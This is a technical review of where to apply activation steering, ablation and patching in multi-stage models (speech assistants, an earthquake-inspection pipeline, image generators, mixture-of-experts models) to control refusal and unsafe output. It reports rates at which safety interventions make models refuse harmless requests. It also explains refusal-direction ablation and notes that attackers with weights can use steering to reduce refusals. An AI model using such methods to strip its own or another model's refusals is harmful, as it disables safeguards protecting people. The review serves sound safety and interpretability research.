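# Where to Intervene in a Multi-Stage AI Model So That Safety Steering Works

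## Model stages, interventions and what it means for a decision to be fixed

Activation steering changes a neural network's output by adding a chosen vector to the numbers that pass between its layers, or subtracting one, while the network runs. It doesn't require retraining the network or rewording the prompt. Safety researchers use it to make language models refuse dangerous requests more reliably, but an attacker with access to the weights can use it to make them refuse less. Many AI systems are chains of several components, and the same vector can transform the answer in one component and do nothing in another. Choosing where to edit therefore requires some idea of where in the chain the decision becomes fixed.

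### A spoken request on its way through the system

The standard parts of an audio model are an encoder, an adapter and a language model, according to the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025). StepFun's speech assistant Step-Audio 2, described in the *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025), has all three. Suppose a user takes four seconds to ask it aloud how to break into a neighbour's email account. The audio encoder, a network trained on tasks such as speech recognition, turns the recording into 25 vectors a second, or 100 in total. The adapter (also called a projector or connector) reduces these to 50 and converts them into vectors that the language model can take as input. Adapters can be very small. The one in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), another model that handles speech, has two layers.

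The language model takes in the 50 vectors with any surrounding text and produces tokens, which are units of text or, here, of sound. A final component turns the sound tokens into a waveform. Step-Audio 2 can also call tools such as web search, which acts as the retriever, and the system appends the results after the audio features, before the spoken reply begins. If the search returns a page about password theft, that page becomes part of the input to every later token. Newer assistants keep the same general structure but divide some of the stages differently. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that emits only 6.25 vectors a second, a "Thinker" that generates text, and a separate "Talker" that produces speech from the Thinker's text and internal representations.

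Each of these functional parts is a stage. A site is a more exact location, specified by a stage, a layer within it, a component of that layer and a token position. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convenience. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, concedes this about a scheme that divides the processing of plain text into seven stores of data. One could merge some of these stores or split others without changing the computation.

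Inside the language model, every token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. If Z stands for these vectors at all positions together, layer l updates them in two steps, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write as:

Z′ₗ = Zₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(Norm(Zₗ₋₁))

Zₗ = Z′ₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(Z′ₗ))

Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and Norm rescales the vectors. Attention and the MLP each add their output to what is already there, so a vector inserted at layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 11 and beyond, unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. (Researchers call it self-repair when later layers partly undo an edit.) After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts each vector into a score for every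 token in the vocabulary, and the system picks the next token from the scores at the last position. Each run produces one token, which the system appends to the input before running the model again (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*, introduction for non-experts). A spoken answer of substantial length takes hundreds of runs, and an engineer can edit one or all of them.

The quickest measure of whether the assistant is about to refuse comes from the very first run. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, define a refusal margin from the scores ℓ of two short lists of opening tokens, a list R of refusal openers such as "I'm" and "Sorry" and a list C of compliance openers such as "Sure" and "Here":

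G(x) = log Σ_{t∈R} exp(ℓₜ) − log Σ_{t∈C} exp(ℓₜ)

If each list has one opener, and the refusal opener scores 5 and the other scores 2, the margin is 3 and the refusal opener is about twenty times as likely as the other.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering needs a direction, and the most common way to find one is a difference of means. The researcher records the residual stream at one site for a batch of harmful prompts and a batch of benign ones, averages each batch, subtracts the benign mean from the harmful mean, and scales the result to length 1. For example, in two dimensions, if the harmful mean is (2, 3) and the benign mean is (−1, −1), their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction v is (0.6, 0.8). Residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. This method captures everything that separates the two batches, including phrasing,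 so calling the result "the refusal direction" often overstates how specific it is to refusal.

Suppose the request about the email account produces the state h = (2, 1) at this site. The component of h along v is the dot product h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Setting α to 5, the distance between the two means, gives the new state (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5) and raises the component along v from 2 to 7. A negative α moves the state in the opposite direction.

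Ablation instead subtracts the component, giving h − (h·v)v. Here that is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives both formulas in this plain form. Foo and Lee also rescale the ablated vector to its original length, here to about (1.79, −1.34), so that the effect cannot be due to a shorter vector.

A push of this size might disrupt a network whatever its direction. The norm-matched random control tests for this by repeating the intervention with a random vector of equal length. In the example, adding (−4, 3), which has length 5 like the steering vector, moves the state to (−2, 4) but leaves its component along v at 2. In thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is similarly close to perpendicular to v. If the random push changes refusals as often as the chosen one, the choice of direction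 does not explain the effect.

Patching overwrites the state at a site with the state the model had at the same site on another input, so it needs no direction. If a harmless request left (1, −2) there, the full patch turns (2, 1) into (1, −2). A narrower patch swaps only the component along v. The harmless state's component is −1, so the result is (0.8, −0.6) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4). This changes the harmful request's state only along v.

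*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes how to run a model on one prompt and save its states, then run it on a similar prompt while overwriting one site with the saved state, and compare the outputs. The experimenter repeats this for every site of interest. The pair of prompts determines what the experiment traces. Swapping states between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while a swap with the Italian version of the same sentence traces the language. Copying a state from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether the clean state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether the clean state is necessary to maintain it.

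Two further tools read internal states without changing them. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a property from those states. The simplest probe is a threshold on h·v. The two means above have components of 3.6 and −1.4 along v, so a threshold halfway between them, at 1.1, classifies the email request as harmful. A property is readable at a site if a probe can recover it there, whether or not the model uses it.

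The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix, normally used only at the end, to the state at an intermediate layer, showing which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. These readings can mislead. At a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, one participant gave a model the series "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". In another of their examples, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" gives "France" as the top reading and "Paris" only third. Yet copying that state into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", which the top reading would not have predicted.

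### Five questions about "where"

"Where does the model decide to refuse?" can mean at least five things, which a toy network with a residual stream of two numbers, (a, b), can distinguish. Layer 1 sets a to 1 if the request is harmful and leaves it at 0 otherwise. Layer 2 adds a to b, which starts at 0. A third layer uses a for something unrelated to refusal, such as attaching a helpline number. The refusal margin is 4b − 2. A harmful request gives (1, 0) after layer 1 and (1, 1) after layer 2, so the margin is 2 and the network refuses. A harmless request stays at (0, 0), so the margin is −2 and the network complies.

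| Question | How to find out | Answer in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Where is harmfulness readable? | Train probes | In a, after layer 1 and at every later layer |
| Where does refusal depend on it? | Remove a | After layer 1. Removing a after layer 2 leaves the margin at 2 |
| Where does an edit change behaviour? | Add 1 to b | After layer 1 or any later layer, even on harmless requests |
| Where does the edit do least damage? | Check what else changes | On b. Editing a after layer 1 also affects the helpline number |
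| Where does the network write the output? | Look at what the unembedding reads | In the final value of b |

In the third row, b is zero after layer 1 on every input, so removing it there has no effect. Adding to it there still produces refusals, so an edit can work at a site that plays no part in the network's ordinary refusals. Applied after layer 1 on a harmful request, the logit lens reads b = 0 and wrongly predicts compliance.

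Published work shows similar separations in real models. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) and *Representation Without Control* (2026) warn that a property that can be read from a model need not be one that an edit can control. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents the reverse, properties that can be steered but not decoded. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, and a successful intervention supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result is enough to claim that the refusal mechanism has been found. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods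 support.

Dependence can also be misleading. Sun and colleagues explain that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, while the capability itself is in the weights of earlier components. Foo and Lee found that the refusal margin of audio models is far more sensitive to edits in the middle and late layers of the language model than to edits at the adapter. They therefore claim to have located what the margin depends on, not where the model computes refusal.

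*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) treats the site of a steering intervention as a design choice and judges it by both how well it steers the model and how much of the model's general ability it preserves. The site with the strongest effect on refusals may not be the best on both measures.

The same paper explains why the place where the output is written gives such impressive and uninformative results. The gap in log-probability between two candidate tokens is linear in the final hidden state h:

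log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = h(x) · (e₊ − e₋)

Here e₊ and e₋ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. Adding α(e₊ − e₋) to the final state therefore raises the gap by α times the squared length of e₊ − e₋, on any prompt. Steering there towards "I'm" and away from "Sure" will produce "I'm" if α is large enough. This follows from matrix multiplication alone, so it would happen even in a model that had never learned to refuse anything. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to its patching experiments on factual recall. The experiments found an early site at the subject of the sentence and a late site at the answer position, and the paper sets the late one aside as expected, because the model reads out its prediction there.

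### When a decision counts as fixed

"The decision is fixed by stage s" sounds like a plain fact about a network. In the toy network it is true or false depending on the edit. Once layer 2 has run, no change to a can alter the refusal, while a change to b still can. So a usable definition has to name a family F of interventions, a set D of inputs, and a behavioural measure B, such as whether a judge who sees the full reply counts it as a refusal. It also needs a small tolerance ε. The decision is fixed by stage s, relative to these, if for every intervention I in F and every site t from the output of s onward,

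Pr over x in D [ B(x, with I applied at t) ≠ B(x) ] ≤ ε

and if some intervention in F, applied further upstream, does change B on a larger share of D. The last site or moment at which the stated kind of intervention still changes the decision is the commitment point.

The condition about upstream sites is needed because an intervention too weak to change anything at any site would otherwise seem to show that every decision is fixed from the start. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) ran into this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They tried to steer a model's answer in the middle of its written reasoning and, as a check, also steered at the point where the model writes the answer, where steering should have worked. Steering at that point changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so they rightly declared the whole experiment uninterpretable.

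The prompts, the measure of the outcome and the meaning of "onward" matter just as much. A blunt request for a bomb recipe may start with a margin of 8 and a borderline chemistry question with a margin of 0.5, so a push that flips the second can leave the first unchanged. A commitment point measured on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence about the other kind. A measure that stops at the first token will miss a refusal that opens with "Sure". "Onward" has to follow the order of computation, not the numbering of layers. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so layer 3 on the fortieth pass runs after layer 30 on the first.

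A related quantity is easier to measure. Boman calls a system sensitive at stage j when altering that stage changes the average error:

Δⱼ = E[error of the original output] − E[error of the output after intervention Iⱼ]

The error is 1 when an answer falls outside the acceptable set and 0 otherwise, so for harmful requests each compliance counts as an error and a positive Δⱼ means that the intervention helped. If the model samples its tokens at random, both averages must also include repeated samples. Boman reports no experiments, but warns that a positive Δⱼ does not show that stage j is the unique root cause.

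In a made-up example, an assistant complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests. Cleaning up the recordings brings that down to 10, so the input has a sensitivity of 0.20. Steering the language model on the original recordings brings it down to 5, a sensitivity of 0.25. The two sensitivities add up to 0.45, more than the total error of 0.30, because either repair alone would have fixed some of the requests. They therefore cannot be shares of the total error. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to make the corresponding point about patching. Restoring one of two components has no effect if the behaviour needs both, and breaking one has no effect if either suffices, so in both cases the experimenter may wrongly dismiss the component. Because Δⱼ is an average, an intervention that repairs ten answers and ruins ten others scores zero. This is why the definition of a fixed decision above counts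 changed decisions rather than changes in the average.

### Why swapping a complete state locates nothing

Replacing the complete state at some stage with the state from a harmless request cannot show where the model decides to refuse, because the swap removes the refusal at every point through which all influence of the input must pass. Let s(x) be the complete state at such a point, and let g be the rest of the computation, so that the output is g(s(x)). Substituting the state from another input x′ gives g(s(x′)), which is by definition the model's output on x′, whatever g is. This applies to the output of the adapter, provided the accompanying text and any retrieved pages are the same in both runs, and to the full set of residual streams after layer 5 or after layer 25. In the toy network, swapping both numbers after either layer 1 or layer 2 turns a refusal into compliance.

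*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) corrupts a prompt containing option markers, names and descriptions, then copies clean states back in and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct description returns. Restoring markers, names and descriptions together recovers at least 0.86 of the preference at every layer, so it doesn't show where the decision is fixed, but restoring the names and markers separately does. Restoring only the name tokens recovers 0.90 at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about zero at layer 24. Restoring only the markers recovers under 0.05 before layer 13 and more than 0.5 at layer 16. The information needed for the choice therefore passes from the names to the markers somewhere around layers 13 to 16. Restoring the markers any earlier fails because those layers then read the corrupted names again.

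A patch at a single token position is not a full bottleneck, since later layers can still draw on the other positions. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) writes this out exactly. Let ψ(h, K) be the response to a state h at one position with K as the rest of the computation, and let primes mark the second input. Then

ψ(h′, K′) − ψ(h, K) = [ψ(h′, K′) − ψ(h, K′)] + [ψ(h, K′) − ψ(h, K)]

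and a patch of h accounts only for the first bracket. So a failed patch at one position does not prove the position irrelevant. A successful one can also be less than it seems, because the state brings a good deal along with it: meaning, how far the computation has got, other context, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) cautions about its own swaps.

Changing a model's internal state can change the next name it writes while apparently leaving its decision unchanged. Han and colleagues tested a model that reasons in writing about several candidates. They replaced the layer-20 state just before it named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The next name matched the transplanted state in 70% of cases, against 9% when the transplanted state came from a random position. They call such success close to expected, since the state just before a name must contain what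 later layers need to produce it. The effect on the model's final answer is more informative, though they treat the experiment as exploratory. The answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no intervention.

Localisation therefore calls for edits that could fail to produce the effect. One option is to swap only part of a state. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) paired recordings that had the same speaker and words but different emotions. At several layers, it swapped the part of the state that lines up with the scores of the answer options, selected directions outside that part, or random directions as a control. A narrow edit can still mislead if the experimenter trains the direction to produce the effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested DAS, a popular method for training such directions, on a film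 review. At the verb in layer 10 of a small Qwen model, patching the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while patching only the trained direction moved it by 0.86. The trained direction had a statistically significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places tested in six models. An effect that large from a fraction of the state looks more like a product of the training than a measure of what the site normally contributes.

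The other option is to freeze part of the network so that the edit cannot change it. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend as the last and finest step, lets a patch reach only one chosen component. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used freezing to study how GPT-J recalls facts. It repeated its patching with the attention modules at the subject of the sentence held in their corrupted state, then with the MLP modules held that way, and concluded that attention there was not an important carrier of the recalled fact. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores while steering refusal and lost only 8.83% of the steering performance across three model families, so most of the effect does not depend on changes in which positions the model attends to. In the speech assistant, the equivalent precaution is to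 keep the retrieved pages the same while steering the language model. Otherwise, a vector that changed only the search query could be mistaken for one that changed the refusal.

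## Steering one stage while the others are held fixed

When a system calls a model more than once, an experimenter can compare stages directly by steering one call, leaving the others unsteered, and seeing how much of the effect remains. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) did this with a system that examines photographs of buildings after an earthquake and issues one of three postings: Green (inspected), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe).

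### An earthquake inspector with two calls

The system is a reconstruction of an earlier one called SeisMLLM, and both of its calls go to the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the perception call, the model is given the photographs and writes a profile of the building's use, construction type and height, with a severity rating for each of six hazards such as collapse or leaning. The system then retrieves the three most similar past cases and any relevant rules from a set of 23. In the reasoning call, the model receives the profile, cases and rules, and the system issues whichever posting the model gives the highest probability.

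The 65 test cases consist of 37 buildings that are truly Red, 11 Yellow and 17 Green. Without steering, the system posted Red on only 10 of the 65, correctly each time, so its recall (the share of unsafe buildings it identifies) was 10/37, or 0.270.

Fear tends to make people more cautious, so Zhou looked for a fear direction in the model. Zhou computed it as the difference between the mean activations for 211 photographs of frightening scenes and 211 neutral ones, at layers 22 to 24 of the language model's 28. Such a vector could easily detect rubble instead of fear, so Zhou first removed photographs that resembled disasters or damaged buildings, which eliminated 45% of the frightening ones. Zhou chose the steering strength, half the distance between the two means, by testing on other emotional photographs, and fixed both the vector and the strength before running the test buildings.

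Steering both calls increased the number of unsafe buildings the system caught from 10 to 28 out of 37, a rise in recall of 0.486. Subtracting the vector eliminated Red postings. A random vector of the same length raised the number caught only to 12, and a happiness vector made the same way raised it to 11.

For the perception-only run, Zhou steered the model while it wrote the profile and switched the vector off before retrieval. For the reasoning-only run, Zhou reused the profile, the retrieved cases and rules, and the complete prompt from the unsteered run, and checked that they matched byte for byte in all 65 cases. Steering only perception raised recall by 0.459 (17 more buildings caught), while steering only reasoning raised it by 0.027 (one more building). The 95% confidence interval for the reasoning-only gain runs from 0 to 0.091, or about three buildings.

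### Discrimination and criterion

More Red postings could mean that the system has become better at telling unsafe buildings from the rest, or only that it has become readier to post Red. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose each building produces some amount of internal evidence of danger. Unsafe buildings produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the system posts Red above some cut-off. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two group averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, so a high c means that the system demands a lot of evidence. With H as the hit rate among unsafe buildings and F as the false-alarm rate among the others,

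d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. It is infinite at 0 and 1, and the unsteered system had no false alarms, so Zhou adjusts both rates:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (unsafe buildings + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (other buildings + 1)

The unsteered system therefore has H = 10.5/38 = 0.276 and F = 0.5/29 = 0.017. The corresponding positions on the curve are −0.59 and −2.11, which give d′ = 1.52 and c = 1.35. With both calls steered, the system had 28 hits and 10 false alarms, so H = 0.750 and F = 0.362, which give d′ = 1.03 and c = −0.16. The table lists these and several other runs, with building counts calculated from the rates in the paper.

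| Condition | Unsafe buildings posted Red (of 37) | Other buildings posted Red (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Both calls steered | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Perception only | 27 | 9 | 1.04 | −0.07 |
| Reasoning only | 11 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| Random vector, both calls | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correct profile, no steering | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.91 |
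| Lower threshold for Red, no steering | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Steering both calls moved the criterion by −1.515 and lowered discrimination by 0.493. The system became much more likely to post Red, but no better at distinguishing when Red was warranted. Someone looking only at recall would have concluded that the system had improved at detecting damage.

The evidence for a loss of discrimination is weaker than the evidence for a shift in criterion, because it depends heavily on the unsteered system having no false alarms (first row). If that system had posted a single Green or Yellow building as Red, its d′ would have been 1.03, the same as with steering, but the shift in criterion would still have been about −1.27. The random vector also lowered d′ by 0.599, more than the fear vector did, with only two false alarms.

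### Does perception decide?

Zhou concludes that control of the criterion originates in perception and not in reasoning. The stage comparison used only one direction, at one strength, in one model, and several features of the design favoured perception. The vector came from photographs, the kind of input the perception call receives, while the reasoning call works from a written profile. The perception call can generate up to 1,024 tokens, and steering affects each token, which then becomes part of the input to the next. The reasoning call only compares the probabilities of three short fixed strings, so a small push has much less chance to accumulate.

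"Held fixed" also means something different in the two runs. In the reasoning-only run, the other stages' outputs stayed the same. In the perception-only run, retrieval and reasoning ran as usual but on a different profile, so the cases and rules they used could change too. The rise of 0.459 therefore includes any effect of changes in retrieval, which can shift an answer on its own. Giving the reasoning call the steered profile with the original cases and rules would separate the retriever's contribution from the profile's direct effect.

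The final row of the table is a more direct problem for the claim. Instead of steering, Zhou lowered the probability that Red needs in order to win, a change made after both calls. This can raise recall from 0.27 to 1. So perception does not fix the decision if the permitted interventions include adjusting the final probabilities. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that perception is the more effective place to apply this particular vector.

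With the same number of Red postings (38), lowering the threshold did worse than steering, with a d′ of 0.529 against 1.027. Zhou uses this comparison as the practical case for steering, but the difference is three buildings (28 hits for steering and 25 for the lower threshold) on one small test set.

Zhou also argues that the unsteered system's problem is not a failure of perception, because the criterion stayed high even when the reasoning call received the dataset's own correct profiles. Yet the profile clearly matters a great deal, since the correct profiles raised the number of unsafe buildings caught from 10 to 23 with no false alarms. Steering with the fear vector caught more unsafe buildings, but it also closed some that should have stayed open.

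Average hazard severity in the profile rose both when Zhou added the fear vector and when Zhou subtracted it, even though the two changes moved the postings in opposite directions. Across buildings, the change in reported severity correlated only weakly (0.308) with the change in posting. Under steering, the profile gave the same construction type as before for only 27 of the 65 buildings. An operator who relied on the profile for anything besides the posting would have reason to worry about these results.

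### What a later stage cannot recover

Only one condition in the table has a much higher d′, the one that gave the reasoning call better information. This is to be expected, because later stages cannot distinguish inputs for which the encoder produces the same output. If e(x) = e(x′) for an encoder e, then g(e(x)) = g(e(x′)) for the rest of the system g, whether or not g is steered. For example, suppose an assistant should refuse certain requests when the speaker sounds like a child, but its encoder keeps the words and discards the voice. Steering the language model can change the criterion so that it refuses these requests from everyone or no one, but cannot make it refuse them only when the speaker sounds like a child.

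*An Empirical Audit of Input Encoders for Multi-Channel Signal Transformers* (2026) describes a case where an encoder actually loses information. If an encoder adds four independent signals of equal variance into one number s, the best linear estimate of any one of them is s/4. That estimate explains a quarter of the signal's variance, and the measured recovery was essentially the same. With encoders that gave each signal its own direction, probes recovered the signals nearly perfectly at the encoder's output and, for every such encoder, still explained 84–90% of their variance on average after three transformer blocks.

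Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does the Sound Go?* that neither the encoder nor the adapter explains why audio models often ignore tone of voice and background sound. They attached five audio encoders in turn to the same language model. Two of the encoders had been trained to transcribe speech and three to reconstruct sound in detail. The encoders trained on reconstruction did worse on emotion and sound captioning, whereas they should have done better if transcription training had discarded the acoustic detail.

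Jo and colleagues then trained probes at the encoder, the adapter and the layers of the language model. The information was still readable in the last layer, even where the model's multiple-choice answers were poor. On one musical dataset, a probe on the output of one of the speech-trained encoders reached 97%, while the model's own answers were right 14% of the time. Next they retrained only the rows of the unembedding matrix for the answer letters, between about 10,000 and 26,000 numbers per task, and froze everything else. This raised accuracy by 30 to 42 points on average, depending on the encoder. Since the retrained rows amount to a linear classifier on the final state, this mostly confirms the probe results. But it rules out irrecoverable loss of information in earlier stages as the main explanation for the failures on these tasks.

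The adapter can change a representation drastically without destroying information. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that the geometric similarity of internal states along the pipeline fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 at the adapter of Qwen2-Audio, a speech model. Probes for paralinguistic properties (how someone speaks, not what they say) still scored close to their peak in the encoder. This adapter is a single linear map from 1,280 to 4,096 dimensions, which can change the geometry while keeping distinct inputs distinct. A steering vector copied from the encoder to the other side of the adapter would not work, since it would not even have the right number of dimensions.

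Encoders can also cause steering to fail. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) compared five multimodal models and found that non-text information generally survived to the last layer, where the model failed to use it. Encoders trained to align with text, however, filtered out much of this information before it reached the later layers. If steering fails to make a model respond to tone of voice, an engineer therefore needs to know whether the encoder removed the information or the model fails to use it. Better steering might help with unused information, but it cannot recover what the encoder has removed.

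### Speech models: encoder, language model or both

Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *SALSA*, compared steering in the encoder, in the language model and in both. They did not take a difference of means. They learned one vector per layer by gradient descent, choosing the vectors that made the correct transcript most probable while all the model's weights stayed frozen. At each steered layer, the state becomes

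h̃ = ‖h‖ · (h + v) / ‖h + v‖

so the vector changes the state's direction but not its length.

The comparison tested Qwen2-Audio on recordings of young schoolchildren, whose speech is rare in training data. It measured word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Without steering, the error rate was 28.60%.

| Training recordings | Encoder steered | Language model steered | Both steered |
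|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27.34 | 27.35 | 24.75 |
| 200 | 21.77 | 26.04 | 21.52 |
| 500 | 18.89 | 25.38 | 19.38 |
| 1,000 | 18.08 | 24.89 | 17.54 |
| 2,000 | 15.84 | 24.79 | 16.61 |
| 13,222 | 14.85 | 25.86 | 19.94 |

Steering the encoder alone gave the lowest error anywhere in the comparison, and with 100 or more recordings it did far better than steering the language model alone. Steering both did better than steering the encoder alone with 200 recordings or fewer and again with 1,000, although some of these differences are tiny. Yegorova and colleagues nonetheless write that steering both does not outperform steering the encoder alone.

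The joint result on the full dataset does not reliably show where steering works. Setting all the language model's vectors to zero turns joint steering into encoder-only steering, so the best joint solution on the training data cannot be worse than the best encoder-only one. If joint steering still does five points worse on new recordings, the cause must be the training procedure or overfitting. Yegorova and colleagues suggest that the extra vectors interfere with the language model's existing linguistic knowledge. This is possible, but the comparison does not isolate that effect.

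The encoder's advantage also depends on steering many layers. On another collection of children's speech, the error was 20.51% without steering and 20.06% with a vector at only the last encoder layer. Vectors at all 32 layers reduced it to 12.07%, vectors at the last 16 reduced it to 12.38%, and vectors at the first 16 reduced it to 18.74%.

The weak result at the encoder's last layer fits with the adapter being linear. If the adapter computes Wh + b, adding v to the encoder's output gives W(h + v) + b, which is the same as adding Wv to the language model's input. Any effect of steering at that layer can therefore be reproduced by adding a vector just after the adapter. The encoder's advantage has to come from edits at earlier layers, which its later layers then process.

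On one dataset of children talking with a virtual science tutor, encoder steering reduced the error from 30.51% to 24.92% when trained on 500 recordings, but raised it to 59.01% when trained on 5,000. Steering a stage can work badly on a particular kind of input even if it works well on average.

These figures all measure transcription accuracy, not safety. Children sound different from adults, so it is unsurprising that the best place to correct for the difference is the part of the system that processes sound. Refusal depends on what the speaker is asking for, and in Foo and Lee's tests it was much less sensitive to ablation at the adapter.

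Even for transcription, the best stage to steer depends on the goal. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, steered the language model of the same Qwen2-Audio, using a difference-of-means vector computed from prompts that ask for a transcript and prompts that ask for something else. Adding this vector made the model transcribe speech without a written instruction. When the prompt already included an instruction, the vector cut the word error rate on one standard set of clear recordings from 2.94% to 2.52%. The language model is evidently a good place to change which task Qwen2-Audio performs, even if the encoder is a better place to improve how well it handles unfamiliar voices.

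### Image generators: text encoder, image backbone or both

In image generation, the outcome is closer to safety. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) propose a method called Conditioned Activation Transport for making image generators less likely to produce violent, sexual or hateful pictures. Their edit depends on the input:

z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average state over all tokens, and T is a small network trained to move the state for an unsafe prompt towards the state for a closely matched safe one, such as a spiderweb tattoo with and without a swastika. C is an optional gate that can switch the edit off when the state does not look unsafe.

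The researchers applied the edit to the second half of the text encoder, the second half of the image backbone (the part that produces the picture), or both. They then used an automatic classifier to evaluate the images made from unsafe prompts.

| Stage steered | Z-Image: unsafe images | Infinity: unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.91% | 31.74% |
| Text encoder | 2.17% | 30.43% |
| Image backbone | 35.65% | 33.04% |
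| Both | 6.96% | 4.78% |

For Infinity, steering either stage alone had little effect, but steering both removed most of the unsafe images. An experimenter who tested one stage at a time would have concluded that neither mattered. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates, either stage may be enough to carry unsafe content into the image, so blocking only one achieves little.

For Z-Image, Chrabąszcz and colleagues again conclude that steering both stages gives the best results, but steering the text encoder alone produced fewer than a third as many unsafe images. Steering both did preserve the match between ordinary prompts and their images slightly better, scoring 0.33, compared with 0.32 for the text encoder alone and 0.35 without steering. Some users might accept more unsafe images for that small improvement.

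The Infinity result is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the gate was active, so steering the text encoder could change the states reaching the image backbone and therefore whether the gate there opened. The backbone edit in the joint run may then differ from the one in the backbone-only run. Second, each model used the same strength for all three options. The joint rows match the best overall configurations that the researchers report, which suggests that they chose the settings with both stages steered and then reused them for each stage alone. A stronger edit to Infinity's text encoder might have worked on its own.

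### Prompts, expert routing and fine-tuning

*Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares three interventions that act at different levels of two mixture-of-experts vision-language models. Each layer of these models contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for every token and sends the token to a few of them. The first intervention adds a safety prompt to the input, the second adds a vector to the router's scores to favour experts associated with refusal, and the third changes the model's weights by fine-tuning.

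Each test request pairs a picture with a question, and the danger in some is apparent only when the two are taken together. For each intervention, the table shows how many harmful requests the model failed to refuse and how many harmless ones it refused, averaged over several versions of the intervention.

| Intervention | Qwen3-VL: harmful not refused | Qwen3-VL: harmless refused | Kimi-VL: harmful not refused | Kimi-VL: harmless refused |
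|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 3.0% | 84.0% | 3.0% |
| Safety prompt | 24.0% | 22.3% | 78.2% | 1.0% |
| Expert steering | 40.4% | 3.5% | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 41.9% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.7% |

On average, prompting helped most in Qwen3-VL and fine-tuning helped most in Kimi-VL, but each also increased refusals of harmless requests. Expert steering did almost nothing in either model. It looked more effective in Qwen3-VL on a separate set of hard image-and-text requests, where the stronger of two settings reduced failures from 57% to 42.5%.

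These experiments hold much less fixed than the earthquake study did, because a prompt changes the input to every layer and fine-tuning changes the computation itself. The table therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of stages. The version of each intervention mattered at least as much as its level. Fine-tuning Kimi-VL on image-focused answers raised its failure rate from 84% to 90%, while fine-tuning it on answers that considered both image and text lowered the rate to 24% but also made it refuse 28.5% of harmless requests. Qwen3-VL refused 56.5% of harmless requests with a prompt about the image alone, compared with 4.5% with a prompt about image and text together.

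Yang and colleagues also tried reading the router scores without changing them. They trained a linear probe on the scores at the last token of the prompt and refused any request that it classified as unsafe. Failures fell to about 4% in both models, with 5.5% of harmless requests refused in Qwen3-VL and 12% in Kimi-VL. The probe needed training examples of each kind of danger. When it was trained without requests that paired an unsafe image with a safe question, it missed 83.4% of them in Qwen3-VL, up from 14.5%.

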